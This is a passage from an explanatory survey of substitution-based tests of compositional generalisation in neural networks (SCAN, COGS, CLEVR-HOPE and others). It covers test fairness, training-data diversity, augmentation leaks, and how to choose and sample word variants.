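Commands with "jump" made up about a tenth of the training throughout, so the scores rose because "jump" appeared in more contexts, not because it appeared more often. Eight contexts were enough to show that "jump" combines with other words as "walk" does. A learner with a rule for verbs would have needed no more, but these networks kept improving as the number of contexts grew.

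Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small translation experiment. They trained a network on 10,000 short English sentences with French translations, and added "I am daxy" ("je suis daxiste") 1,000 times. They then tested "daxy" in eight other templates, such as "you are daxy" and "he is not daxy". Each template had occurred in training with 22 different fillers on average, but the network translated only "he is daxy" correctly. It got all eight right with "tired", which had occurred in 80 different constructions.

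### Familiar words in a new template

Loula and colleagues doubted that the "jump" result had much to do with combining meanings. They saw it mainly as a failure to learn a good embedding for a new word quickly. To separate the two problems, they used only words that the network knew well and withheld combinations of them. They trained the network that had done best overall for Lake and Baroni on all of SCAN except the commands that contain a particular phrase, and tested it on those. (They also left out the matching phrase with "turn", because it behaves differently from the other verbs.)

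| Withheld phrase | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Test commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| jump around right | 98.43% | 0.54 | 1,173 |
| [verb] opposite right | 47.62% | 17.72 | 4,476 |
| [verb] right | 23.49% | 8.09 | 4,476 |
| [verb] around right | 2.46% | 2.68 | 4,476 |

The first condition was the only one in which other verbs had filled the template in training. It used three, though one would have been almost enough. The network failed inconsistently on "[verb] around right". It handled "jump right after walk around right" correctly but got "walk around right" alone wrong, turning left once instead of right.

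The two conditions in between show that phrase length explains only part of the difficulty. Loula and colleagues suggest that "opposite right" was easier than "around right" because the network has to repeat a step twice rather than four times. But "[verb] right" is shorter than either, and a network trained on "run left" and "run opposite right" still usually failed on "run right". Results for "opposite right" also varied widely between runs, so the average is a poor guide to any single run.

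These results are hard to place in Hadley's classification because it depends on what counts as a position. If the places after "opposite" and "around" count as the same position, "right" has already occupied it in "jump opposite right", so the test on "[verb] around right" requires only weak systematicity, and the network fails even that. If they count as different positions, "right" has never appeared in the one after "around", and the test requires strong systematicity. A report of a substitution test is therefore clearer if it lists the withheld combinations than if it only names a degree of systematicity.

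The boundary between a seen and an unseen template is not sharp. In another experiment, Loula and colleagues started with no examples of "[verb] around right" in the training data, then gradually added commands that used a single verb in that template. Accuracy on "jump around right" reached about 70% with 64 added commands and peaked with 512. They concluded that the network was collecting evidence about specific cases rather than forming a general rule.

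### From subject to object

SCAN has no subjects or objects, so it can't reproduce Hadley's otter. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test that can. The model reads an English sentence and writes its meaning as a logical formula. For "A hedgehog ate the cake" the formula is

`*cake(x4) ; hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)`

The numbers are the positions of the words, counted from zero, and the asterisk stands for "the". The agent is the one who eats, and the theme is the food. If "hedgehog" has occurred only as a subject, the test might be "The baby liked the hedgehog", with the formula

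`*baby(x1) ; *hedgehog(x4) ; like.agent(x2, x1) AND like.theme(x2, x4)`

The training set has 24,000 ordinary sentences, the meanings of 140 separate words, and 15 exposure examples, one for each word whose use the model will have to extend. "Hedgehog", for example, appears in only one sentence, while many other nouns occur as both subject and object. The ordinary test has 3,000 sentences from the same grammar as the training sentences. The generalisation test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases, all of which a single trained model has to handle. Eighteen cases are lexical and put a known word in a known structure where it has not occurred before. The other three are structural and require a new structure, such as deeper nesting.

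One exposure per word is a strict condition, but Kim and Linzen had reasons to think people need very little exposure. In one study they cite, children just under three used an invented verb in the passive after hearing eight different examples of it in the active.

Kim and Linzen trained a transformer and two versions of the LSTM, a common recurrent network, from scratch. One version read sentences only forwards, the other in both directions. They then repeated the experiment with 100 exposures per word:

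| Network | Ordinary test | Generalisation, 1 exposure | Generalisation, 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 35% | 63% |
| LSTM, forwards | 99% | 32% | 54% |
| LSTM, both directions | 99% | 16% | 50% |

With one exposure, the generalisation scores had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points across runs that differed only in seed, while the ordinary scores hardly varied. The averages also understate the effect of exposure, because they include the structural cases, which stayed at or near zero. On the 18 lexical cases alone, the transformer's score rose from 41% to 73%.

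The results for common nouns allow a direct comparison between a noun that the network has met in another position and one that it has met only by itself. Each cell gives the accuracy with 1 exposure and then with 100:

| Noun in training | Noun in the test | Transformer | LSTM, forwards | LSTM, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Object | 31%, 86% | 18%, 91% | 5%, 93% |
| Object | Subject | 87%, 86% | 51%, 97% | 28%, 98% |
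| By itself | Object | 6%, 82% | 1%, 1% | 5%, 5% |
| By itself | Subject | 17%, 83% | 3%, 0% | 2%, 0% |

With one exposure, a noun seen in another position was easier than one seen in isolation in nearly every comparison, as the order of novelty would predict. With 100 exposures, the LSTMs went above 90% on nouns seen in sentences, where each exposure was a different sentence. They did not improve on isolated nouns, which have only one possible example, so the extra exposures were presumably repetitions. The transformer still improved greatly on isolated nouns. How much novelty a network can handle therefore depends on its type as well as on the training data.

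Proper nouns were harder than common nouns in most of these cases, although their formulas are simpler. After training with "Lina" as the subject of one sentence, the transformer handled the name correctly as an object 30% of the time, and the two LSTMs did so 6% and 0% of the time. Kim and Linzen have no definite explanation, but they mention that proper nouns were less frequent in training. They compare this gap to the one between "jump" and "turn left", where a seemingly minor change in form also had a large effect on the score.

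Vegner and colleagues count every case in COGS as a test of strong systematicity. They are right about the positions in which words are tested. But Kim and Linzen planned gaps for only 15 of about 600 words, which is hardly a significant fraction of the vocabulary, so COGS would probably not satisfy the strictest reading of Hadley's requirement.

### Later training recipes

These scores come from small networks from 2018 and 2020 that learned each task from scratch, and later methods raised many of them considerably. According to Kim and Linzen, Jonathan Gordon and colleagues had already solved all of SCAN's tests with withheld verbs by the time COGS appeared. Their network is equivariant by design, so whatever it learns about "walk" also applies to "jump". It passes because its designers specified which words belong to the same class, much as Niklasson and van Gelder specified the class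 of the symbol s. The same methods had made very little progress on longer commands.

In *Compositional Linguistic Generalization in Artificial Neural Networks*, Kim (2021) noticed that networks tested on COGS often wrote a formula with the wrong word in it, such as one in which Emma saw Audrey when the sentence was "Emma saw Lina". Kim therefore trained the transformer to translate sentences word by word alongside the main task, which greatly improved its results on the lexical cases. Training the networks to label each word's grammatical category had mixed results. Neither approach solved the structural cases.

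The structural scores depend partly on how the formulas are written. Vegner and colleagues describe a revised version from 2023, ReCOGS, which removes irrelevant symbols from the output and weakens the link between a word's position and its number in the formula. The same types of network did much better on new structures in ReCOGS, even though the meanings are unchanged, so some of the original failures were failures to produce an awkward notation.

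For all these networks, a tester can look up exactly how often and where a word occurred in training. With a model trained on a large part of the internet, it is much harder to establish that a word is unseen in any of these senses.

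## What the training data must contain

A wrong answer on an unseen filler counts against a model only if the training data contained enough information to work out the right one. One requirement is the word's meaning, which Lake and Baroni supplied with the bare command "jump". It is less clear whether the rest of their data was enough. Only three other verbs showed what "twice" and "around left" do, and a learner had some reason to expect exceptions, since "turn" follows a different pattern.

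Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair if the training data are sufficient for the kind of generalisation it requires. If a test is unfair, a failure may be due to the data rather than the model, and no other model could have done better. A tester can check whether a test meets their definition of fairness before training any model.

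### Fairness and the lookup table

A training set counts as fair if a baseline learner that only memorises can train on it and get a perfect score on the test. The learner receives each training example as a tree that shows how the parts combine, along with the correct value of every part. For each operation in the tree, it stores the inputs and the output in a table. To answer a new example, it works up the tree and looks up each step in the table, and if an entry is missing it has no answer. It always gets a perfect score if the training set contains every operation with every input that operation can receive.

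Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with eight sentences of logic. Each has a truth value (T or F), an arrow meaning "if ... then", one of two operators, and a second truth value. The operator ¬ reverses the value after it, and ε leaves it alone. The arrow gives F only when its left side is T and its right side is F. Four of the eight sentences are enough for training:

| Training sentence | Entry for the operator | Entry for the arrow |
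|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | εF = F | T ⇒ F = F |
| T ⇒ ¬F | ¬F = T | T ⇒ T = T |
| F ⇒ ¬T | ¬T = F | F ⇒ F = T |
| F ⇒ εT | εT = T | F ⇒ T = T |

The table now has both operators with both inputs and the arrow with all four pairs of inputs. For the unseen sentence T ⇒ ¬T, the learner finds ¬T = F in the third row and T ⇒ F = F in the first, so the answer is F. The other three unseen sentences work the same way. At least four training sentences are needed, because the arrow has four input pairs and each sentence supplies only one.

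The training data must also include the values of the parts. In all four training sentences the two truth values are opposites, so a learner trained only on the final answers could ignore the second value and still get every training sentence right. It would then evaluate T ⇒ ¬T as true and T ⇒ εT as false, both of which are wrong.

A fair test can still be very hard. Geiger and colleagues built a much larger one, in which a model must decide whether one artificial sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The lookup table solved it perfectly. Four standard networks had the same 500,000 training examples, including the values of the parts, but scored between 47% and 54%, where guessing would give 33%. One of them had reached 98% on the training data. Two networks whose wiring followed the tree of the task scored 80% and 90%. Since the data were sufficient, Geiger and colleagues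 could attribute the standard networks' low scores to their design.

Applied literally, the definition makes one kind of substitution test fair and the other unfair. The unchanged-answer test of Shi and colleagues is fair, at least in its standard setting, because "jump twice" is in the training data. Once the learner knows that "jump_0" means JUMP, it can look up what "twice" does to JUMP. The other kind is unfair because "jump" occurs only by itself in training, so the table has entries for "twice" with WALK, RUN and LOOK but not with JUMP. The lookup learner fails this test, and it would also fail on "dax twice", which people find trivial.

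Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) give a more generous reading in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*. They count an operation as covered if it has received inputs of the same logical form, even if the particular input is new. On this reading, a test can fairly include a new verb after "twice" or a familiar noun in a new position, but not a new phrase structure.

### The dispute over new structures

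The disputed example comes from COGS. In its training data, nouns modified by a prepositional phrase appear only as objects, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The pizza in the oven burned". The formula for "the pizza in the oven" contains a relation between pizza and oven, and the operation that joins a subject to its verb has never received an input of that form. The test is therefore unfair even on the generous reading, as are the other two structural cases in COGS.

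Transformers scored 0% on this case. *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) draws the conclusion in its title from this result, and describes lexical generalisation, by contrast, as "smart template filling". *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) uses a programming language designed to describe what transformers can compute to argue that they can in principle do the task, and that the problem lies in learning it. The training data seem to be a large part of that problem. The system in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), which is based on explicit grammatical operations, scores 100% on all 18 lexical cases. It scores 0% on modified subjects because the operation that attaches a modifying phrase on the subject's side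 of the verb never occurs in training.

Jabbar and colleagues went further in 2025 and argued that the test is not well-posed. According to Moisio and colleagues, Jabbar's group showed that a lexical case becomes harder if the tested word is no longer used like others of its class, and that the structural case becomes easier once some of the test sentences are in the training data. The group also showed that pretrained language models, which were trained on ordinary text containing modified subjects, handle the structural case easily.

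Moisio and colleagues reply that this shows only that these structural cases are harder than these lexical ones. They also found the 2019 definition ambiguous, because its condition is presented as sufficient for fairness and then called a minimal requirement. They accept that the condition is sufficient but deny that it is necessary, because people understand structures they have never seen. Their example is a sentence whose subject, the thing that impressed Noah, is a clause of more than thirty words about a hedgehog, a cake and a burrow. Hardly anyone will have seen a subject with that exact structure, yet the sentence is easy to follow.

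That example is weaker than it looks, since readers of English have met many long subjects. *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language* (Kim and Smolensky, 2024) provides better evidence because it controlled what learners saw. English-speaking adults who had observed modifiers in only one position tended to produce them in other positions, even when the resulting structures were disfavoured in English. So it is reasonable to ask whether a network does the same, although the adults, unlike a network trained only on COGS, already knew a language.

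It is more useful to ask how much evidence the training data contain that members of a class behave alike than whether they rule out every exception. If they had to rule out every exception, no test of generalisation would be fair. Jabbar and colleagues are right that the COGS training data don't settle whether subjects can have modifiers, since a language in which only objects can have them would fit the data equally well. But the SCAN training data would also fit a language in which "jump twice" means something irregular, and few people would call that test ill-posed.

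### More verbs, same amount of data

Moisio and colleagues measure this evidence by type diversity, the number of different words or constructions of one grammatical type in the training data. "A cat" and "the mice" count as one construction because the same rule builds both, while "a cat on a mat" counts as another. Individual words are counted separately, so SCAN has a diversity of four for ordinary verbs. Adding thousands of commands with "walk" would not change that number.

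In *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*, Patel and colleagues added new verbs to SCAN, such as "swim" and "clap", each with its own output symbol and the same grammar as "walk". They discarded original commands to keep the training set from growing, so with 100 verbs, each verb had only about 130 commands. "Jump" still occurred only by itself in training, and the test set was unchanged. Both a transformer and an LSTM improved as the number of verbs rose, until their scores were nearly perfect. The transformer could do well with as few as 2,000 training commands, less than a fifth of the original number.

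A likely explanation is that a separate rule for each verb becomes harder to learn as the number of verbs grows. With three verbs and thousands of commands for each, a network can fit the data by learning how each verb combines with every modifier. With 100 verbs and few commands for each, it is easier to learn one rule for all of them. That rule helps with "jump" only if the network also processes it like the other verbs, and Patel and colleagues found signs that it does. The more verbs there were in training, the closer the embedding of "jump" was to those of the other verbs. They did not establish why training has this effect.

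Another of their experiments separates learning the rule from learning the new word. They first trained a transformer on 50 verbs, then trained it further on the original SCAN data, which has three regular verbs and "jump" only on its own. When this further training updated the whole network, the transformer did very poorly on the test. When they froze everything except the embeddings and the output layer, it was nearly perfect. The network evidently had a rule that would work for "jump", and ordinary training on a narrow set of verbs was enough to damage it.

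Each new verb has to appear in several commands. Patel and colleagues made one training set in which 10% of the verbs had 500 commands each, 30% had ten, and the rest had one. The networks performed poorly, although the number of verbs was the same as in sets that had worked. Less uneven distributions did little harm. Larger networks also did worse than smaller ones on these small datasets, probably because they could memorise more, but adding verbs reduced the problem.

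The effect holds when more than one verb is withheld. When ten verbs appeared in training only by themselves and 100 others appeared in the full range of commands, the best transformer got 94.5% of 77,060 test commands right. It also didn't matter much which command contained the withheld verb in training. When "jump twice" was the only training command with "jump", networks scored near zero with the original three verbs and almost perfectly with 100.

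### 120 training sets

Patel and colleagues changed only the number of verbs. Moisio and colleagues wanted to know whether structures follow the same pattern as words, and what happens when different kinds of diversity compete for space. They made a modified SCAN with three levels, withheld one item at each, and added nonce words that behave like it:

| Level | Withheld item | Only example in training | Similar items added |
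|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | jump | jump | 0, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Verb phrase | opposite | walk opposite right | 0, 1, 10, 30, 60 or 90 |
| Whole command | vp2vp3vp1 | vp2vp3vp1 walk look run | 0, 4, 8 or 16 |

A nonce verb such as "qwert" works like "walk", so that "qwert left twice" becomes LTURN QWERT LTURN QWERT. A nonce modifier arranges a verb and its turns in a new way, so that "walk avaa left" becomes LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN. Words at the highest level put three verb phrases in a particular order. The word "vp2vp3vp1" moves the first phrase to the end, so the output of its one training example is LOOK, RUN, WALK. Moisio and colleagues count the two higher levels as structural generalisation because the network has to extend a way of arranging phrases.

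The three numbers take 5, 6 and 4 values, so their combinations give 120 training sets. The researchers trained a small transformer on each set with 14 different seeds, for 1,680 networks in all. The sets were nearly the same size, between 440,520 and 467,840 tokens, except the one with no additions, which had 388,263. They drew no conclusions from that set alone.

Accuracy on the withheld item was between 0% and 3% when the training data had little diversity at the relevant level, and rose to between 60% and 90% at all three levels when it had a lot. Structures did not need noticeably more diversity than words. This is good evidence against the view that transformers have a special difficulty with structure, though SCAN makes the task easier than COGS does, because a single word marks each structure in SCAN, whereas a prepositional phrase in COGS may begin with "in", "on" or "beside".

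Diversity at one level could help or harm another. These are the average scores on "jump", with no additions at the level of whole commands:

| Nonce verbs added | No nonce modifiers | 90 nonce modifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 14% |
| 90 | 93% | 76% |

Adding new modifiers helped a little when there were few verbs but lowered accuracy by 17 points when there were many. Moisio and colleagues attribute the drop to the fixed size of the training set, since each added item leaves fewer examples for the others. Results varied a good deal between seeds, but the reversal is not limited to these four cells. Across all the training sets, the rank correlation between the number of modifiers and accuracy on "jump" was 0.86 with 10 nonce verbs and −0.67 with 90. A tester who can add only a limited number of items should therefore start with items of the same type as the withheld one.

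The new items should probably also resemble the withheld one fairly closely. Accuracy on "opposite" stopped improving after about 60 new modifiers. "Opposite" produces three output symbols, and only five other arrangements of that length are possible. The sets with 30 new modifiers already contained all five, so any further additions had other lengths.

The experiment also shows that the distance between training and test data is a poor guide to whether the training data are sufficient. Keysers and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a test of this kind is harder the more its combinations of basic elements differ from those in training, which they called compound divergence. Higher divergence was associated with lower accuracy in their data, but with higher accuracy across the 120 training sets, because every nonce verb in the training data makes the data less like the test set, which contains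 none.

### Modified subjects in COGS

The COGS training data has about 400 nouns but only three kinds of noun phrase: a simple phrase such as "a cat", a proper noun, and a noun with a prepositional phrase, which never occurs as a subject. If generalisation depends on diverse training data, this imbalance could explain why structural generalisation looked so much harder than lexical generalisation on COGS.

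In *ReCOGS*, which revised the COGS notation, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) suspected that the order of the symbols made modified subjects hard. Among other changes, they added phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" to the training data, and accuracy rose from 0% to 24.7%. Moisio and colleagues repeated this and got 32.0%, but accuracy fell to 0.2% when they kept the new phrases only where they occurred in subjects. If the order of symbols had been the obstacle, the phrases in subjects should have worked equally well on their own, because the tested sentences have their modifiers in the subject.

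The training data apparently had to contain both kinds of modifier in the same position, because nothing else connects them. If "painting the spaceship" and "on the plate" both modify objects, the network can treat them as the same kind of phrase. If "painting the spaceship" also modifies subjects, the network then has some basis for handling "on the plate" there too.

In the main experiment, Moisio and colleagues added one construction after another to the training data and trained 12 networks on each version. Each row below includes everything above it:

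| Addition to the training data | Example | Accuracy on modified subjects | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, but enlarged | Mary saw a cat on a mat | 1.7% | 1.7 |
| participial phrases in subjects | a dog eating a bone | 6.2% | 4.3 |
| the same in objects | saw a cat chasing a mouse | 16.8% | 8.5 |
| adjectives | a big dog | 26.0% | 13.7 |
| relative clauses | a mouse that walked | 55.4% | 18.2 |
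| plurals | big dogs | 69.3% | 12.7 |
| verb tenses | will walk | 73.3% | 10.2 |
| two artificial constructions | big dogs a1 a bone | 92.4% | 1.9 |

None of these versions contains a subject with a prepositional phrase. The additions made the data 60% larger, so the first row is a control for size. For this control, Moisio and colleagues enlarged the original training set by the same amount with more sentences of the same kinds, made by swapping in other words of the same class. Accuracy was 1.7%, against 2.1% before the enlargement. The tenses are a second control, because they make the data more varied without adding any kind of noun phrase. They raised accuracy by only 4 points, less than half the standard deviation.

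The effect across the series is large, but each construction's contribution is unclear because each gain may depend on the constructions added earlier. Part of the last gain, from 73.3% to 92.4%, may also come from the artificial constructions' close resemblance to the tested structure rather than from diversity as such. "Dogs a1 a bone" consists of a noun, a linking word and another noun phrase, just like "dogs on a bone". The network still has to generalise, though, because the artificial constructions have their own labels in the formula.

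Results on SLOG, an extension of COGS with many more structural cases, were more modest. Extra diversity and changes to the formulas' format together raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. With more varied noun phrases, accuracy on one case of nested clauses rose from almost zero to about 80%. Accuracy on subjects with a relative clause rose only from 0.0% to 1.8%. Moisio and colleagues don't claim that enough diversity would make transformers perfectly systematic, and accuracy usually levelled off below 100%. They also tested only transformers, with one set of training settings per experiment.

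### Colours and shapes

Models that answer questions about pictures show the same pattern. *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) uses computer-generated scenes of blocks that differ in size, colour, material and shape. Its dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, has 29 versions, each withholding one pair of attributes from training. In one version, the training pictures and questions include no rubber cylinders, although rubber cubes and metal cylinders are common. The systematicity gap is the difference in accuracy between questions about the withheld pair and questions about familiar pairs.

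More training data improved the overall performance of the main model, a transformer, but the gap settled at 5 to 6 percentage points. The number of possible combinations mattered more. Two materials and three shapes give six combinations, and for pairs withheld from groups of six the gap settled at 7 to 14 points. Eight colours give 16 combinations with material and 24 with shape, and for pairs withheld from these larger groups the gap was typically close to zero, even though each combination had fewer examples.

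All the pairs with high diversity involve colour, which may simply be an easy attribute. To rule out this explanation, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran a further experiment with colour and shape alone, in which the training data contained 4, 8, 16 or 24 combinations. The gap was again wider with fewer combinations. A remaining weakness is that the model used an existing object detector, which may already have encoded some information about shapes.

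del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) found a still larger effect in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*. They trained a transformer to name the shapes of objects, with certain combinations of colour and shape missing from the training data. With eight colours, it almost always named the wrong shape for a missing combination. Guessing would have been right a third of the time, so the model must have learned to infer the shape from the colour. More data with the same eight colours made it slightly worse. Raising the number of colours to 216 improved accuracy on the missing combinations by 89 points, and training on a quarter of the data with 216 colours worked far better than training on all of it with eight.

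del Río and colleagues had expected this because more colours make it harder to memorise every combination. There may be a second reason. Among 216 shades, some are very similar, so a missing combination can have a near neighbour in the training data. Nonce verbs in SCAN have no neighbours of this kind, which makes them cleaner evidence that diversity itself helps.

### Diversity and data augmentation

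Adding nonce verbs to a training set closely resembles data augmentation, which generates extra training examples from existing ones. Several augmentation methods also work by substitution, and some raise scores on the withheld "jump" commands considerably. Whether such a score is still evidence of generalisation depends on which words the method puts into which templates.

GECA, a method that Jacob Andreas published in 2020, finds fragments that occur in the same contexts and swaps them elsewhere. On SCAN this produces training commands that combine "jump" with other words. Patel and colleagues point out that a model's success after such training doesn't show that it generalises, because the training data now includes the kind of combination that the test was meant to withhold. "Primitive mutation", which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2022, can turn "walk left twice" into "walk2 left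 twice", with the new output symbol WALK2. This adds a verb that behaves like the others but leaves the combined "jump" commands unseen.

Moisio and colleagues describe the difference as one of purpose. Augmentation that recovers the test items helps someone who wants a better model, because the model no longer needs to generalise to them, but someone who wants to know what the model can infer has to keep those items out of the training data. Both aims are legitimate, but the scores aren't comparable, even if both training sets started from the same data.

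A leak can be hard to spot because the added sentences may not look like test sentences. In one version of their experiment, Wu and colleagues gave "painting the spaceship" the same label in the formula as a prepositional phrase. This made "painting" equivalent to a preposition for the network, so subjects containing it were examples of the withheld structure. When Moisio and colleagues repeated this with the new phrases only in subjects, accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 0.2% for the same English sentences with a separate label. Testers who add data should therefore compare both its inputs and its outputs with the withheld items.

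## Choosing and sampling the variants

Once the templates and training data are settled, the tester has to choose words for the slot. Taking the first few that come to mind is risky, because a variant usually differs from the primitive in several ways at once, and a few variants may be poor evidence about the rest of the class.

### What each kind of variant changes

To the word forms, synonyms and category members that Shi and colleagues distinguish, other testers add nonce words, names and numbers.

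| Variant | Example | What the swap tests | What else may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respelling | doughnut → donut | whether the model links two forms of a word | frequency, split into tokens |
| Synonym | aubergine → eggplant | whether it treats words with one meaning alike | frequency, tone, shades of meaning |
| Same category | new york city → houston city | whether its rule covers the category | plausibility, known facts, the right answer |
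| Nonce word | jump → dax | whether it can apply the rule to a new word | split into tokens, likeness to real words |
| Name | John → Lina | whether the rule holds for any individual | frequency, gender, known facts |
| Number | 100 → 171 | whether the rule holds for any value | length, difficulty of any arithmetic, the right answer |

Shi and colleagues' "jump_0" falls between two rows. They present it as another form of "jump", but their networks process it as a single unfamiliar token, so in practice it is a nonce word with a familiar meaning.

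Replacing a word with a respelling or synonym is convenient because the right answer stays the same, but the two words are seldom equally common. *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language* (2021) tests models that translate English into Dutch on 20 pairs of British and American words. The results were least consistent for "flautist", "aubergine" and "ladybug", which are among the rarest words in the set. Those scores may reflect how rarely the words appeared in the training data rather than how the models handle synonyms in general.

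Two words may also fail to be synonyms in a particular sentence. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model rewrite test questions with synonyms. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, 23 models lost 7.7 points on average. In one published example, a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the rewriting changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs", the theory's name, to "Ladder of necessities", even though the instructions were to preserve technical terms. On a reading test where the rewriting had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged, the loss was only 3.4 points. The tasks differ in other ways, but part of the loss on MMLU probably comes from damaged questions. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), which finds its synonyms with tools made for medical vocabulary, cites earlier work in which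 such swaps often had little effect.

A swap can also make the task harder without changing the answer. Wold, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models*, ask yes-or-no questions about the people and papers of an invented university. In one example, they replace "Professor2" with "the supervisor of GraduateStudent5", who is the same person. The model now has to work out who supervises the student before answering the original question, so a new error may have nothing to do with the rule under test. Likewise, replacing 100 with 171 would make a multiplication harder, though not the ADV question "can undergrads take 100 ?".

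Nonce words have no facts associated with them, but some resemble real words that do. *PhantomBench* (2026) measures how often language models make things up about concepts that don't exist. The researchers also looked for answers in which a model had silently replaced the invented concept with a real one of nearly the same spelling. Reclassifying those answers would have lowered the rate of made-up answers by only 0.45 points on average. However, that benchmark has thousands of concepts, and a single nonce word that resembles a real word matters more in a test with only five.

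Frequency is the easiest of these side effects to control. BLiMP is a collection of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, and a model passes an item if it gives that sentence the higher probability. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) fills BLiMP's 67 constructions with words from three frequency bands. Words in the top band occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and those in the bottom band between once in 60 million words and once in 6 million. Rare words lower the probability of both sentences in a pair, so the comparison still tests the grammar.

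From the top band to the bottom, average accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. Accuracy on agreement between words, as in "this book" against "these book", held steady or rose. The largest losses came on items that require information about a particular word. One item tests whether "herself" can refer to a bhikkhuni, which is easy for anyone who knows that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun. Failing it reflects a gap in vocabulary and should not count against the model's grammar.

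### The synonym test of Hupkes and colleagues

An artificial language allows much tighter control than English. In the synonym test of Hupkes and colleagues, a string operation and its synonym had exactly the same effect. In one version, the two were also equally common and occurred in the same kinds of context, so they differed only in form. The recurrent network still gave different outputs for 20% of the pairs in that version, which rarity can't explain.

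Making the synonym rare and keeping it away from other operations raised the recurrent network's figure from 20% to 40% and the convolutional network's from 5% to 42%. Nearly all of the convolutional network's trouble with synonyms therefore came from how they were distributed in training, compared with half of the recurrent network's. Rarity and isolation changed together, so the design doesn't show which one caused the increase. A third version, with a rare synonym in varied contexts, would have separated their effects.

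Testing consistency requires making the swap, because comparing embeddings can miss a difference. In the recurrent network, the embeddings of a word and its synonym were about equally far apart in both versions, yet consistency fell by 20 points.

Consistency is harder to interpret in ordinary language, where a question may have several good answers and a sentence several good translations. For *The paradox of the compositionality of natural language*, annotators examined 900 inconsistent pairs of translations from the synonym test and a related one. Only 24% of the inconsistencies in the synonym test involved the translation of the synonym itself. In the rest, some other part of the sentence had changed, often harmlessly. But some changes were errors, and in one sentence "doughnut" was occasionally translated as "ezel", the Dutch word for donkey.

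A model that picks its words partly at random can also give different answers to the same input. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures this by sampling several answers to each wording of a question. On one set of questions, two answers from Qwen-3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% when it was different. Without the first figure, a reader would attribute all of the second to the change in wording. The experiment reworded whole questions, but a substitution test can use the same control by running each original sentence twice.

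### Which words the variants stand for

A score on twenty verbs is useful mainly as an estimate of the score on a larger set of verbs, and the tester needs to specify that set. It could be all verbs, verbs that occur at least once per million words, or verbs that the model would itself use in the template, and a model can do well on one of these sets and badly on another.

Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, demonstrated this with agreement between subject and verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet is/are on the table". Existing tests used a few hand-picked verbs per template, such as "like", "hate" and "love". Newman and colleagues put a long list of verbs into the same templates and computed two scores. Write c for the sentence up to the slot and whatever follows it, ℓ₊ for the correct form of a verb and ℓ₋ for the incorrect one.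 The equally weighted score is the share of verbs for which

P(ℓ₊ | c) > P(ℓ₋ | c).

Every verb counts the same, so this score measures whether the rule holds for verbs in general. The model-weighted score is

Σ P(ℓ₊ | c) / Σ [P(ℓ₊ | c) + P(ℓ₋ | c)],

where both sums run over all the verbs. It is the probability that the model gets the form right when it chooses the verb itself, so likely verbs count for more. These are some of the results for one version of BERT, a language model from 2018:

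| Template | Hand-picked verbs | Long list, equally weighted | Long list, model-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | 100% | 94% | 99% |
| Verb in a reported statement | 89% | 67% | 92% |
| Phrase between subject and verb | 93% | 83% | 91% |
| BLiMP's templates | 90% | 73% | 81% |

In reported statements, the same model with the same templates scores 67% or 92%, depending on which population the verbs are drawn from. It scores 89% on the hand-picked verbs, which greatly overestimates the 67% and is close to the 92% only by luck.

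The long list had 3,562 verbs, but Newman and colleagues kept a verb only if both of its forms were single tokens, which left 980 for this version of BERT. The verbs they dropped are presumably rarer on the whole. Scores were already lower for verbs to which the model gave a low probability in the sentence, so the full list might well have produced an even lower score.

White and Arase, however, found that models still get agreement right when the words are rare. The two findings are compatible because a common verb can be unlikely in a particular sentence, and because White and Arase tested models that are several years newer. Anyone sampling by frequency therefore has to choose between a word's overall frequency and its probability in the template.

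### Four sampling plans

| Plan | Example | What the score describes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | all listed cities in GEO | the whole list | the list may be incomplete or too long to use |
| Random sample | five names drawn from a course catalogue | the list, with some error | can miss a small group entirely |
| Stratified sample | the three bands of FreqBLiMP | each group separately | the tester has to know the groups in advance |
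| Hand-picked set | "like", "hate", "love" | those words | people tend to pick common, unproblematic words |

Using every variant is best when the list is short enough. For GEO, Shi and colleagues did this, with 39 variants for the city, 9 for the river, 49 for the state and 8 for the capital.

A random sample gives a fair estimate of the average but can easily overlook a problem. Suppose that a model fails on every name with a hyphen, and that such names make up a share q of a long list. The probability that n random names include none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 10% and n = 5, that is

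0.9⁵ = 0.59,

so in 59% of cases the tester would see no sign of the problem. It takes 29 names to bring the figure below 5%. And if one hyphenated name does turn up among the five, it makes up 20% of the sample, twice its share of the list.

Stratified sampling ensures that every group the tester has thought of appears in the sample. For example, the tester can draw some names with hyphens and some without, then weight the two results by their shares of the list to recover the overall average. Stratifying doesn't help with groups nobody has thought of, so it makes sense to draw at random within each stratum.

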